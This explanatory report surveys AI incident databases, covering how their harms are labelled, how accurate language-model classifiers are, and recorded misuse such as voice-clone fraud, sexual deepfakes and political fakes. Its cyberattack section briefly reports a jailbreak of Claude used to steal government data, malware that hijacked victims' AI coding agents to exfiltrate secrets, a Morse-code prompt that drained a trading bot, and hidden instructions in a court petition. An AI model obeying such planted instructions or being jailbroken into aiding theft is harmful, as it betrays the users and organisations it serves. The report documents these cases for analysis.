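In the April 2025 version, the tool sent two requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model for each incident. For the first, the model read the reports, summarised the incident, identified the harms, and assigned the MIT domain, subdomain and causal labels. For the second, it rated the severity of each harm. Mylius had found that commentary in the reports contributed to mistakes. An indignant article, for example, might make a minor harm look serious. The model therefore received only structured information about the harms for the second request, not the original reports.

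The tool also produced a confidence rating for each incident and a short justification for each decision. Readers who doubt a label can check its justification, which often makes a mistake easy to understand.

The MIT domains leave out physical and financial harm, so Mylius added a severity scale based on CSET's taxonomy. Five of its original ten categories covered material harm to infrastructure, property, finances, the environment and people's bodies. The other five covered toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, and damage to rights, democratic norms and privacy. The current version, in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 categories, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The company Arcola AI now builds and runs the classification software.

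Each category has five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". An earlier page, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, numbered them from 1 to 5. The lawyer's brief would presumably be rated low for financial loss, since a fine and some wasted fees are small compared with the largest frauds. It would probably be rated above negligible for epistemic harm, and it would be negligible for physical harm because nobody was hurt.

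The "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. A hiring program that rejects women therefore gets the same physical-harm rating as a robot that slightly bruises someone, if the bruise counts as negligible. The level can also include serious harm that went unreported, such as a deepfake victim's severe distress when the article about the incident never mentions it. For most purposes, it is better to count the incidents above the negligible level than to average all five levels.

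Levels are also not comparable between categories. Mylius does not claim that a 3 for financial loss is as bad as a 3 for physical harm, so adding up an incident's ratings would give a meaningless total. Because the scale applies to one incident at a time, it misses harms that build up over many events. MIT gives the displacement of workers as an example.

### How accurate are the labels?

In April 2025, Mylius reported that spot checks suggested the tool's severity ratings differed from those a human would have given by one or two points on a five-point scale for roughly 20% of incidents. A few incidents had much larger differences, some of which Mylius could trace to sparse or inconsistent reports. Differences were more common in qualitative categories, such as harm to democratic norms, than in categories with something to count.

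MIT is more positive on its current page, where it reports that the tool now agrees with the consensus of human experts about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other. It gives no figure and describes the article on this result as forthcoming. Mylius's earlier finding may be compatible with it, because the tool has changed since April 2025 and two experts may themselves disagree on a fifth or more of the ratings. Matching an expert is a good result, but it doesn't establish that the labels are accurate if experts often disagree.

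*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which AIID curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because the reports were incomplete. The paper therefore uses only the order of the severity levels, without assuming that the gaps between them are equal. This avoids false precision but doesn't show which of two conflicting ratings is right.

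If the tool rates as many incidents too high as too low, the totals may be nearly right even though many individual ratings are wrong. But if it usually labels hallucinations as a lack of capability, while most human annotators would choose misinformation, a larger dataset won't remove the difference. If the company behind a tool switches to a new model without relabeling older incidents, categories can also grow or shrink over time because the classifier has changed.

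MIT advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative and to confirm them with further analysis. The labels are probably good enough to find cases and to show that one domain is several times as large as another. I would put little weight on a difference of a few percentage points between neighbouring categories.

The AIM's labels deserve at least as much caution. Its model assigns an entry's harm type and severity from only three articles, and the OECD's methodology page gives no accuracy figures. The tracker's model can use all the reports in an AIID entry, including any court filings and later corrections.

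### Does any taxonomy cover the whole AIID?

Sources appear to disagree about how much of the AIID has been classified because they refer to different sets of labels. Sidhu and colleagues state that nobody has applied any of the AIID's own taxonomies to the full database. Mylius processed every AIID incident in April 2025, and MIT says it rates each incident in the database on its current scale.

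The AIID hosts three taxonomies: CSET's, GMF and MIT's. According to its *List of taxonomies*, the people and organisations that contribute the taxonomies are responsible for them. Human annotators had to apply CSET's taxonomy and GMF incident by incident, and covered only part of the collection. The AIID's copy of the MIT labels came from Mylius's tool and covers only 988 incidents, at most about two-thirds of the 1,460 that Mengesha and colleagues reported for about May 2026. The copy is probably a snapshot from around the time of Mylius's first analysis. The tracker on MIT's website has the fuller set of labels.

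So Sidhu and colleagues are right about the labels hosted by the AIID, and MIT's claim concerns its own tracker. Percentages based on the AIID's copy describe an older set of incidents, and those based on CSET's labels describe an even smaller set. Neither set necessarily represents the database today.

The AIID has its own fields for the AI system's developer, its deployer and the harmed parties. In the lawyer's case, the developer would be the chatbot's maker, the deployer would be the lawyer or law firm, and the harmed parties would include the opposing client and the court. Atherton and McGregor also provide tags for harmed interests such as privacy and "information integrity". These tags help users find similar cases, but they don't fully classify harms or causes.

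### Why keep several taxonomies?

Sidhu and colleagues argue that agreeing on a single taxonomy matters less than agreeing on a single definition of an incident. A legal definition determines what a company must report, so conflicting definitions create difficulties for companies that operate in several countries. Taxonomies can coexist in one database because they describe different aspects of the same event. The AIID has allowed multiple taxonomies from early on, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify an incident differently.

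*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examines 499 publicly reported incidents and records the type of harm, the underlying failure and the people harmed as separate items. Most of the incidents arose from the way people used the systems, but the harm fell on people other than the users. A taxonomy of only harms or only causes would have missed part of this pattern. Warnings aimed at users may therefore do little when somebody else is harmed. In the lawyer's case, any warning the chatbot displayed did not stop the opposing client from having to pay for searches.

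Using several taxonomies also gives a database some protection against changes in technology. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods in use before transformers would now put most incidents under "other". Harm categories such as injury and financial loss go out of date more slowly. If a database has both technical and harm categories, its maintainers can revise the technical ones and still compare injuries over time.

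The main drawback is that figures from different taxonomies are hard to compare. Two analysts can report different shares of "misinformation" from the same incidents because they define it differently, and a reader who doesn't check the definitions may conclude that one of them is wrong. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories can cover everything without overlapping and still be specific enough to be informative. This will probably be difficult, because incidents like the lawyer's brief are hard to divide into separate categories. The chatbot's unreliability, the lawyer's trust in it and the false citations were all essential parts of the same event.

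Overlapping taxonomies are most useful when they cover the same incidents. To learn which technical failures cause the largest financial losses, a researcher would need both GMF and CSET labels on each incident, but most incidents in the AIID have neither. A language model could apply both schemes to the remaining entries with fairly little effort, but it could not reliably identify a technical cause that no journalist, court or company had made public.

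## Which kinds of harm fill the databases?

Deliberate misuse is the most common kind of harm in the AIID. The best breakdown comes from the MIT tracker, whose software assigns every AIID incident to one of the seven MIT domains. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports the counts from a copy of the tracker's data dated 10 June 2026, when the tracker covered 1,498 incidents. It now covers 1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The last column of the table gives the closest everyday word for each domain.

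| MIT domain | Incidents | Share | Nearest everyday label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% | Misuse |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% | Error |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% | Bias, mixed with harmful content |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% | Hallucination, mixed with other falsehoods |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% | None |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% | None |
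| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% | None |

### How well do the everyday labels fit?

"Misuse" fits the malicious-actors domain well, but some misuse probably falls in other domains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, reports that about half of the 1,498 incidents are labelled "intentional". That is roughly 750, so at least 180 or so must be outside the malicious-actors domain. Some of these are probably attacks on AI systems, which belong under privacy and security, or hateful material that somebody used AI to produce. Others may not be misuse in the ordinary sense, because the label covers any harm that was an expected result of pursuing a goal. It could apply, for example, when an employer uses an AI tool to cut staff, knowing that people will suffer. Misuse therefore probably accounts for between 38% and half of the incidents.

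Errors are spread across more domains. A robotaxi misjudging the road belongs under system failures, but the tracker may file a chatbot's invented fact under misinformation, even though the chatbot also failed at its task. Together, these two domains hold 510 incidents, or 34%, but that total still leaves out some errors. For example, a facial recognition match that wrongly links someone to a crime could go under discrimination if the software is known to perform worse on that person's racial group.

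The discrimination and toxicity domain includes more than bias, so 16% is probably too high for bias alone. For example, the AIID's first entry is in this domain, but the harmed parties are children, and the tracker's model scored it 3 out of 5 for malicious content. This suggests that the children were exposed to something unsuitable rather than treated unfairly. The published counts do not separate these two kinds of case.

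The fit is worst for hallucinations, because the misinformation domain also includes other falsehoods and some hallucinations may fall under other domains. The share of hallucinations could therefore be higher or lower than the domain's 13%.

Part of the difficulty is that the software has to assign each incident to a single domain, so the shares add up to 100% but don't show which incidents fit more than one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests that a future version could score how relevant each of the seven domains is to an incident. A chatbot's false accusation against a real person could then count as both misinformation and a privacy harm.

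Only 2% of incidents in the AIID are labeled "pre-deployment", a figure that has less to do with AI than with the database's rules. Editors presume that disputes over training data fall outside the database, and newspapers seldom report what goes wrong inside a company before it releases a product. The figure is therefore poor evidence that developing AI is harmless.

### Would another classifier find the same mix?

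The June 2026 update also describes a small test of the labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative compared eight language models' labels with that final set, using the reviewers' level of agreement before their discussion as the standard. Most of the models came close to that standard when choosing the domain.

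This is encouraging, but the test covered only ten incidents. A single changed label moves a score by ten percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate error rate. The share for malicious actors is 17 points higher than the share for system failures, and only a large, one-sided error would reverse that order. Discrimination is only three points ahead of misinformation, so a slightly different reading of the definitions could reverse their order. The tracker was using Claude Sonnet 4 at the time of the test, and its operators plan to relabel every incident with a newer model and revised instructions. This will probably change some of the shares in the table, even for old incidents.

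Atherton, the AIID's editor, sorted new entries by theme in two roundups, one covering the 109 added between February and April 2026 and the other covering the 148 added between May and July. His groupings provide a useful check because they do not depend on the MIT definitions. The categories changed slightly between roundups, so the table below merges a few of them.

| Atherton's grouping | February–April | May–July | Share of both |
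|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 | 19% |
| Political misinformation and influence operations | 16 | 25 | 16% |
| Errors in legal, policy and journalistic documents | 10 | 19 | 11% |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 | 10% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 | 9% |
| Sexual deepfakes and other intimate-image abuse | 11 | 12 | 9% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 | 9% |
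| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 9 | 11 | 8% |
| Policing, public services and civil rights | 7 | 8 | 6% |
| Gambling, pricing, employment and profiling | 3 | 5 | 3% |

Scams, political manipulation and sexual imagery are mostly deliberate, and together they make up 44% of these entries. That falls within the 38% to 50% estimated for misuse from the tracker's labels. The match is approximate because the political group includes a few accidental errors. In one, the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified an authentic photograph of a graveyard in Iran as showing an unrelated disaster.

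The groupings also allow a rough guess that hallucinations account for about a tenth of new entries. Most entries in the group covering legal, policy and journalistic documents concern fabricated citations or quotations. But that group also includes an opinion article that two Australian newspapers removed because its author had not disclosed using Copilot, and it leaves out hallucinations in other settings, such as medical notes.

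Neither roundup has a group for bias. Biased decisions would mostly fall under policing and public services or under employment and profiling. These two groups together make up only 9% of the entries, and many of those entries concern something else, such as surveillance or petrol prices.

These shares depend heavily on what the editors were researching. Of the 25 political entries from May to July, 14 concern Kosovo, where Atherton had searched for neglected cases. Without those 14, there would have been fewer political entries than entries about physical systems.

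### How the mix has changed

A growing share of documented incidents involves misuse. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that the software attributes to humans rather than AI. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also rose each year, and this subdomain now accounts for the vast majority of incidents in the malicious-actors domain. Its growth doesn't come from financial fraud alone, since targeted manipulation is a broader category. The share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period.

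Much of the change comes from systems that generate images, voices or video. Incidents involving them have multiplied since 2022 and now make up around half of those reported. Deepfake video is the most common purpose of the systems in the tracker. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often before 2023. Since then, deepfake video has accounted for more incidents than all three combined.

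Booth also reports that incidents with malicious actors have increased eightfold since 2022. Part of this increase reflects the growth of the database as a whole. Booth says total incidents grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, drawing on Stanford University figures, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Together, these figures imply that the total in 2025 was about three and a half times its 2022 level, so the share of incidents with malicious actors must have roughly doubled.

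The falling share of incidents attributed to lack of capability does not necessarily mean that there were fewer such failures. If they had made up 30% of incidents in 2024 and 20% in 2025, they would have numbered about 70 in the first year and 72 in the second, because the total number of incidents grew.

Booth describes a decrease in reports of misinformation and discrimination in 2025, while incidents in the human-computer interaction domain rose. That domain includes cases in which a chatbot reportedly reinforced a user's delusions. But Booth's figures for 2025 seem to run only to October, which may explain part of the decrease.

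Figures for past years can also change, because the AIID keeps adding old events. For example, six of the entries from February to April 2026 concern fake medical advertisements that circulated in Croatia and Bulgaria in 2024. These entries slightly increase the share of scams recorded for 2024. If editors had instead searched for old cases of biased hiring software, the trend towards misuse would look a little weaker.

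Even so, the shift is too large and too steady for these effects to explain all of it. Progress in the technology is another plausible cause. As Booth points out, some harms come from a technology's limits, such as a self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist, while others come from its progress. Better image and voice generators make fewer mistakes, but they are also more useful to fraudsters. As systems improve and become cheaper, one would expect roughly this shift from failures to misuse, although the shift alone doesn't show whether harm has increased.

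### What the OECD found in the AIM

The OECD's February 2026 study of trends in the AIM sorts media reports by subject instead of by cause. It uses 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. It groups the themes into those with a growing share, those that attracted attention intermittently, and those with a declining share.

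As with the tracker's shares, a declining theme makes up a smaller share of the total but may still have produced more reports than before. This is quite likely in the AIM, because its total has grown so fast. Help Net Security gives a recent average of more than 300 incidents a month and a peak of 435 at the start of 2026.

The intermittent group is the most useful addition to the MIT figures, because yearly shares would hide it. A theme that fills the news for only three weeks can have the same annual total as one that is reported steadily all year. An update to the chatbot Grok in late December 2025 probably caused one such burst of coverage, by letting people sexualise photographs of real women and children on a large scale. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and the British media regulator opened an investigation. Treating either January 2026 or a quiet month before it as typical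 for this kind of harm would be misleading.

### Where do the AIID and the AIM agree?

Both databases grew through 2025, and synthetic media is prominent in both. It is a separate theme in the OECD's study, and the two databases contain similar stories. In November 2026, for example, the AIM added an entry about an AI-generated photograph that had set off a political and legal dispute in Galicia, Spain. That entry would fit among the AIID's political entries. But both databases rely heavily on the press, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent surveys would be.

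Hazards, which are harms that have not happened, are the largest difference. They made up 37% of the AIM's records in about May 2026. The AIM's entries include official warnings about AI, such as one by China's spy chief in September 2026. A breakdown of the AIM that includes hazards therefore partly measures what people fear, which may differ from the harms that occur. For example, cyberattacks and threats to national security probably appear more often in official warnings than wrongly denied benefits do.

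The categories also overlap. The OECD's child safety theme could include a teenager who makes nude images of classmates, which would probably fall under misuse in the tracker, and a companion chatbot that discusses suicide with a child, which might fall under human-computer interaction. A cyberattack that succeeds because a company's AI agent was badly secured could fall under any of three MIT domains. A theme's share in the AIM can therefore differ from a domain's share in the AIID without the two databases giving conflicting evidence about the harm that occurred.

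The two collections also differ in timing. The AIM's monthly figures follow the news closely, including sudden bursts of coverage, so the AIM is probably the better source for when the press took up a subject. The AIID is probably better for harms that drew only local attention at the time.

### How severe are the incidents?

Counts by domain give every incident the same weight, however severe. The second and third entries in the AIID, both from 2018, each add one to the system failures domain's total of 314. In one, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, and the tracker's model rated the direct physical harm to the workers 2 out of 5. The other covers the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which the model rated 4.

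Although fraud fills the largest domain, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) received a 1, or negligible, for direct financial harm. Only 10, fewer than 1%, received a 5. Many of the low ratings are unsurprising, since nobody loses money when a student makes a fake nude image of a classmate. Others may be low because the reports contain no information about losses.

Two of the newest entries on the AI Incident Database's front page in November 2026 illustrate the difference. One is about a manipulated video in which a Slovenian surgeon appears to recommend a supposed cure for parasites. The country's medical chamber warned the public about it but did not report how many people bought the product. The other is about a romance scam in Taiwan whose organisers allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. A model given only the published reports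 has little basis for rating the financial harm in the Slovenian case above negligible, whatever the buyers lost.

To address such gaps, the tracker rates each type of harm three times: once for harm directly associated with the incident, once for secondary harm, and once for harm the model infers from the available information. Giudici and colleagues summarise each set of ratings as a score that rises as more incidents receive high ratings. The score would be 0.25 if every incident received a 1 and about 0.92 if every incident received a 5.

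| Type of harm | Direct | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Civil rights | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Financial | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Differential treatment | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Democracy | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Physical | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Property | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Infrastructure | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Environmental | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All of the scores are near the bottom of the range because most incidents involve only one or two of the ten types of harm and get a 1 for the rest. A low score for physical harm therefore means that few incidents hurt anyone physically, though those few may still have been terrible. Financial harm rises from fourth to first when the model rates inferred harm, which supports the idea that news reports often leave out financial losses. This is weaker evidence of how large those losses were, because the model's ratings of inferred harm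 are guesses.

Harmful content has the highest direct score, and its ratings have worsened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports that the share of incidents rated negligible for toxic and malicious content has fallen each year for the past seven years, which fits the growth of deepfakes. Environmental harm is at the other extreme, with only one incident rated above negligible for direct damage. AI's environmental damage, such as that caused by data centres' electricity use, builds up gradually and seldom produces an event that an editor could record.

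Giudici and colleagues also calculate how concentrated the ratings are for each type of harm, and environmental harm ranks first, followed by infrastructure, property and physical harm. They suggest that these types may deserve closer examination when people set priorities, but caution that a high value does not indicate greater severity. The caution deserves more emphasis than the suggestion, because environmental harm ranks first on the strength of nearly all its ratings being 1. It scores 0.461 on their main index, close to the 0.462 it would score if every rating were the same, and it would score just as high if nearly all its ratings were 5.

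The European Union's AI Act offers another way to judge how serious the incidents are. It bans some uses of AI as an unacceptable risk and puts strict duties on others that it considers high-risk. The tracker's software places 5% of incidents in the banned group and 26% in the high-risk group, so more than two-thirds involve uses that the Act regulates more lightly or not at all. These labels are among the tracker's least reliable, though. In the test on ten incidents, four of the eight models agreed with the human reviewers less often than chance would predict until the researchers clarified the instructions.

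People also disagree about the severity ratings. The two reviewers in the test scored only 0.31 for agreement on severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The finding that most incidents cause little direct financial harm probably still holds, because hundreds of ratings would have to be wrong to overturn it. The number of incidents rated 5 is much less certain, and another pair of reviewers might have found five or twenty.

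That uncertainty matters because losses from fraud can be very uneven. The ten highest-rated incidents may well have cost more than the 1,166 lowest-rated ones combined. To find out, a researcher would have to go back to the reports and add up any losses recorded there.

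## What does the recorded misuse consist of, and whom does it harm?

Misuse is the largest category in the AIID, and most of it is fraud, sexual imagery, political deception or cyberattacks. All of these existed before generative AI. In the first three, offenders mainly use AI to imitate people easily and convincingly. In cyberattacks, AI does part of the attacker's work.

### Fraud with borrowed voices and faces

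In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over the alleged $28 million romance scam described above, according to Focus Taiwan's *57 indicted over NT$900 million voice-cloning romance scam* (2026). The copy of the article in the AI Incident Database describes a ring organized much like a sales company, with separate teams for finding leads and for handling new and returning customers. Members posed as women on dating apps and persuaded men to buy expensive goods and services. Police also arrested shop owners who had allegedly cooperated.

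Romance fraudsters have long used other people's photographs, but a phone call could expose someone whose voice did not match the profile. Voice-changing software let the ring put almost anyone on the phone.

The AIM has at least two entries on what appears to be the same ring. The OECD's *AI Voice-Changing Technology Used in Large-Scale Romance Fraud Scheme in Taipei* (2026), from July, covers the arrests and puts the losses at "millions of NT dollars". The OECD's *AI Voice-Cloning Used in Major Romance Scam in Taipei* (2026), from August, covers the auction of a Ferrari and other luxury goods that the authorities had seized. Neither summary includes the prosecutors' later, much larger total.

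Other large cases in the AIID involve similar organisations. Atherton lists a call centre in Tbilisi that allegedly used AI-driven scripts to take $35 million from over 6,000 people, and a Canadian ring that allegedly cloned voices in a $21 million "grandparent scam" against elderly people in 46 US states. In this decades-old scam, a caller pretends to be a grandchild who urgently needs money. It used to depend on a bad line or a confused listener, but a cloned voice can also fool someone who knows the grandchild's voice well.

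Most fraud entries involve fewer people and smaller sums. In cases Atherton added in 2026, a senior in Ontario was the target of a nearly $1 million cryptocurrency scam that used a fake video of Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, and a father in Somerset, England, reportedly lost £140,000 to a fake version of Martin Lewis, a well-known consumer adviser. In Florida, scammers reportedly fabricated pictures of two families' missing dogs and asked for money to pay the vet.

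Scams can cause harm beyond financial loss. Of the 22 scam entries that Atherton lists for February to April 2026, 13 involved health products such as supplements, joint-pain remedies and eyedrops, often promoted with a fake endorsement from a real doctor. Atherton points out that such videos can affect people's decisions about their care. They also harm the doctors, who may have to spend time convincing patients that they never recommended the product.

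Scammers also target companies. In a 2024 case, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were fake. In 2025, scammers tried a similar scheme on the Norwegian bank DNB, using live imitations of its chief executive and chief financial officer in a Microsoft Teams meeting. Atherton reports that the bank recognised the attempt and stopped it. The AIID has an entry for the attempt because the database includes near harms.

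### Sexual deepfakes and abuse material

The victims of sexual deepfakes are mostly women and girls, and they often know the offender. One AIID entry from February 2025 covers explicit images of up to 60 students at a secondary school in Victoria, Australia. Another covers an Ohio man who pleaded guilty after prosecutors alleged he had used AI to forge intimate images, including child sexual abuse material, in a harassment campaign. At least six of the 23 entries in this group from February to July 2026 involve images of school pupils.

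Harassment with intimate images used to require a real image or the skill to forge one. Now an ordinary photograph from social media is enough, so people who have never taken or shared an intimate picture can become victims. Men are sometimes victims too, usually of extortion. In Kansas, somebody reportedly used fake nude images to extort a man.

Europol's Operation Cumberland, at the other end of the scale, investigated at least 273 suspects in 19 countries over AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The AIID records it as one entry, although nobody knows how many children's likenesses the material used. Police and child-protection hotlines keep separate registers with much larger counts.

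### Political deception

Entries about political misuse seldom include a number of victims or a sum of money. In February 2026, before an election in Bulgaria, a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles with AI-generated pictures reportedly spread posts by the party There Is Such a People. In Kosovo, AI-generated videos reportedly showed voters arriving at an airport from abroad to support the politician Albin Kurti. About two weeks later, another set of videos showed voters from abroad opposing him.

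Campaigns have always staged enthusiasm, and fake accounts are as old as social media. AI can generate fake supporters, so nobody has to hire people or steal their photographs, which can be traced. This harms voters, who get a false impression of what others think, and the people impersonated in some of the videos.

Whether this changes elections is disputed. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a national election in 2024, despite many predictions of one. Raza argues that the harm came instead from sexual images made by the victims' peers and from scam calls with cloned voices. In a 2025 roundup, Atherton objected that similar arguments define cause too narrowly, since many small deceptions can make an information environment less reliable even if none of them swings a vote. That may be true, but database entries cannot settle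 it, because they show that somebody made and circulated a video but seldom how many people believed it.

Raza's conclusion matters for defence because researchers have mostly prepared for fake videos of public figures. Of the 389 papers on detection methods that Raza classified, 71% targeted such videos and only one dealt mainly with sexual images made by peers. Raza acknowledges that the search probably missed some work at security conferences. The contrast also seems less sharp than Raza makes it, because fake public figures are common in the AIID's fraud entries. A detector built to catch fake election videos of a prime minister might also catch fake videos of a prime minister promoting cryptocurrency.

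### Cyberattacks

In a 2025 case, attackers hid malicious code in packages of Nx, a tool that programmers use to build software. According to Atherton, the code reportedly used AI coding agents already installed on the victims' computers to find and send out passwords and other secrets. The attackers could therefore leave part of the search to the victims' own software. Malware has stolen secrets for decades, but attackers previously had to specify where it should look.

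In another case, somebody reportedly jailbroke Anthropic's Claude, getting around its safety rules, and used it to help steal sensitive data from the Mexican government. According to Booth, Anthropic revealed in November 2025 that it had intercepted a large-scale attack that used its Claude Code assistant. By July 2026, the AIID had an entry on a ransomware operator reportedly driven by a language model.

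The direct victims are mostly organisations, although the stolen data may concern many individuals. Atherton's summaries of these cases don't state any losses, so the cases are hard to compare with the frauds.

### How much skill does misuse need?

The standard reference on this question is *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu et al., 2024), an early study from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google. It covers 191 cases collected from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024. It distinguishes exploiting what a system can do, such as generating a voice, from attacking the system itself, for example by jailbreaking it or corrupting its training data. Nearly nine in ten cases involved only the system's ordinary capabilities, and most needed little technical expertise.

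The finding is even stronger if research demonstrations are excluded, because uses of ordinary capabilities then account for about 99% of the tactics the study recorded. Its breakdown by goal contains 249 uses of a tactic. Of these, 30 were attacks on AI systems, and 28 of the 30 were research demonstrations. The other two, neither of them a theft or a break-in, were a chatbot without the usual content restrictions and a tool that lets artists spoil their pictures for companies that use them as training data.

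That figure is probably too high for misuse as a whole. Marchal and colleagues caution that jailbreaks may occur without publicity. A journalist reporting on a fake nude image usually sees the image but cannot tell whether its maker had to bypass a safety filter.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the finding. Atherton's roundups for February to July 2026 contain 113 entries on scams, political fakes and sexual images, and hardly any of their titles suggest an attack on an AI system. However, four things seem to have changed.

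- Real attacks on AI systems now appear in the record. Besides the Claude jailbreak, somebody reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. A petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the court's AI tool. These are still few, but unlike the two cases from 2023 and early 2024, they served theft or deceit.
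- Fraud has become more prominent relative to politics. Influencing opinion was the most common goal in the 2024 study, with 27% of the total, and scams and fraud had 18%. In Atherton's roundups for those six months, scams slightly outnumber political entries, even with the many entries from Kosovo. The comparison is rough because the 2024 study counted tactics and included content farms, which mass-produce cheap articles and books for profit and which the AIID would often exclude.
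- Some offenders have specialist help. The arrests in Taipei included AI engineers. The AIID also has an entry on 007TG, a purportedly AI-powered platform that scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds reportedly used.
- AI agents can now carry out steps of a cyberattack. In the 2024 study, cyberattacks were the goal of only 3 of the 249 recorded tactics.

The third change is compatible with the original finding. If engineers build a voice changer or a scam platform, the people who use it need hardly any skill. The operation may be sophisticated, but the person on the phone only has to follow a script. That person may also be a victim. In one entry, captors in Myanmar reportedly forced a trafficked worker to run scams on such a platform.

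### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed someone under 18 or created a credible risk of doing so. Of these, 1,143 came from the AIM, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AIID. The results therefore depend mainly on the AIM, which tends to record one event several times. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates but caution that related events may still have separate records.

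Two researchers coded each incident independently and then resolved their disagreements. They assigned each incident at most one harm to the child, at most one wider harm to society, and one main "failure mode", the mechanism most directly involved. Jiao and colleagues then compared the codes from before disagreements were resolved, using a random sample of 150 incidents. Agreement was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, where 1 is perfect agreement. By convention, researchers want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings on failure modes as provisional.

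The most common harms concerned the child's dignity and identity (475 incidents) and psychological health (409). Physical harm was much less common (85). Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. In many of these the child never used the AI system, so age checks and content filters for young users would not have helped.

The main failure modes fall into four groups:

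| Where the main failure lay | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, product design and compliance with rules | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of personal data | 59 | 4% |

Misuse accounts for a much smaller share of incidents here than in the AIID as a whole. This is probably partly because many harms to children come from products such as companion chatbots and video feeds, where nobody intends to hurt them. The share also depends on how incidents are coded, as the sexual cases show.

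### When misuse is also a design failure

Jiao and colleagues describe in detail a 2023 incident in Almendralejo, Spain, in which students used a commercial "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, which then circulated in messaging groups. The study codes the case as malicious use. It also lists the tool's lack of any restriction on depicting identifiable minors as a contributing failure, but the totals don't include this failure because each incident has only one main failure mode.

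Other cases that could count as misuse are coded as something else. Of the 447 incidents of sexualisation or exploitation, Jiao and colleagues code only 100 as malicious use. They code 138 as violations of "contextual norms", such as expectations about consent and a child's age, and 78 as failures to comply with rules. Someone probably meant harm in most of these, but the coders probably often judged that a product's design or a company's conduct was the more important failure. Another team could reasonably have coded many of them as misuse, and the moderate agreement on failure modes suggests that this would happen.

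The MIT labels have a similar limitation. The AI Incident Database's entry on a woman in Taiwan who lost NT$2.64 million to fraudsters posing as the singer Andy Lau has the intent label "intentional". The label is correct for the fraudsters but does not cover a developer who unintentionally made the fraud easier.

The burst of sexualised images from Grok in early 2026 shows why the omission matters. By one estimate that Booth cites, the chatbot was producing 6,700 such images an hour. After a public outcry, its developer, xAI, limited image generation to paying subscribers and said that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Users intended the harm, but if a company can prevent much of a harm by changing its product, the earlier design was also part of the cause. *Video Deepfake Abuse (2025)* argues more generally that companies' choices predictably shape misuse.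 It describes how communities devoted to making sexual images without consent formed within months of the release of Stable Diffusion 1.0, an image generator that people could modify and run themselves.

Developers can reasonably reply that no safeguard stops every determined user and that a voice changer has many harmless uses, but this defense is much stronger in some cases than in others. Whoever jailbroke Claude had to get past existing safeguards, while Grok's users apparently faced few. A website built to undress people in photographs is intended for abuse, so it has no safeguard that could fail. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, in a case that the AI Incident Database also records. All of these are misuse, but the remedy is better safeguards in the first case, basic safeguards in the second, and closing the site in the third.

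The databases often lack the information to tell such cases apart. More than a third of the AIID's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. Atherton told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, reports implicate Meta but do not mention which tools the scammers used. The AIID's entry on a Hong Kong romance scam, in which police intercepted HK$34 million, lists the developer only as "Deepfake technology developers".

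## What do the recorded errors, hallucinations and biased decisions consist of?

About half of the incidents in the AIID do not carry the tracker's "intentional" label. In most of them, people were using an AI system for an ordinary purpose, such as driving, screening job applicants or writing a legal brief. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives the clearest account of how such uses go wrong. She started from more than 200 AIID incidents that CSET had already annotated, looked at the events between a system's deployment and the harm, and found six recurring patterns, or mechanisms:

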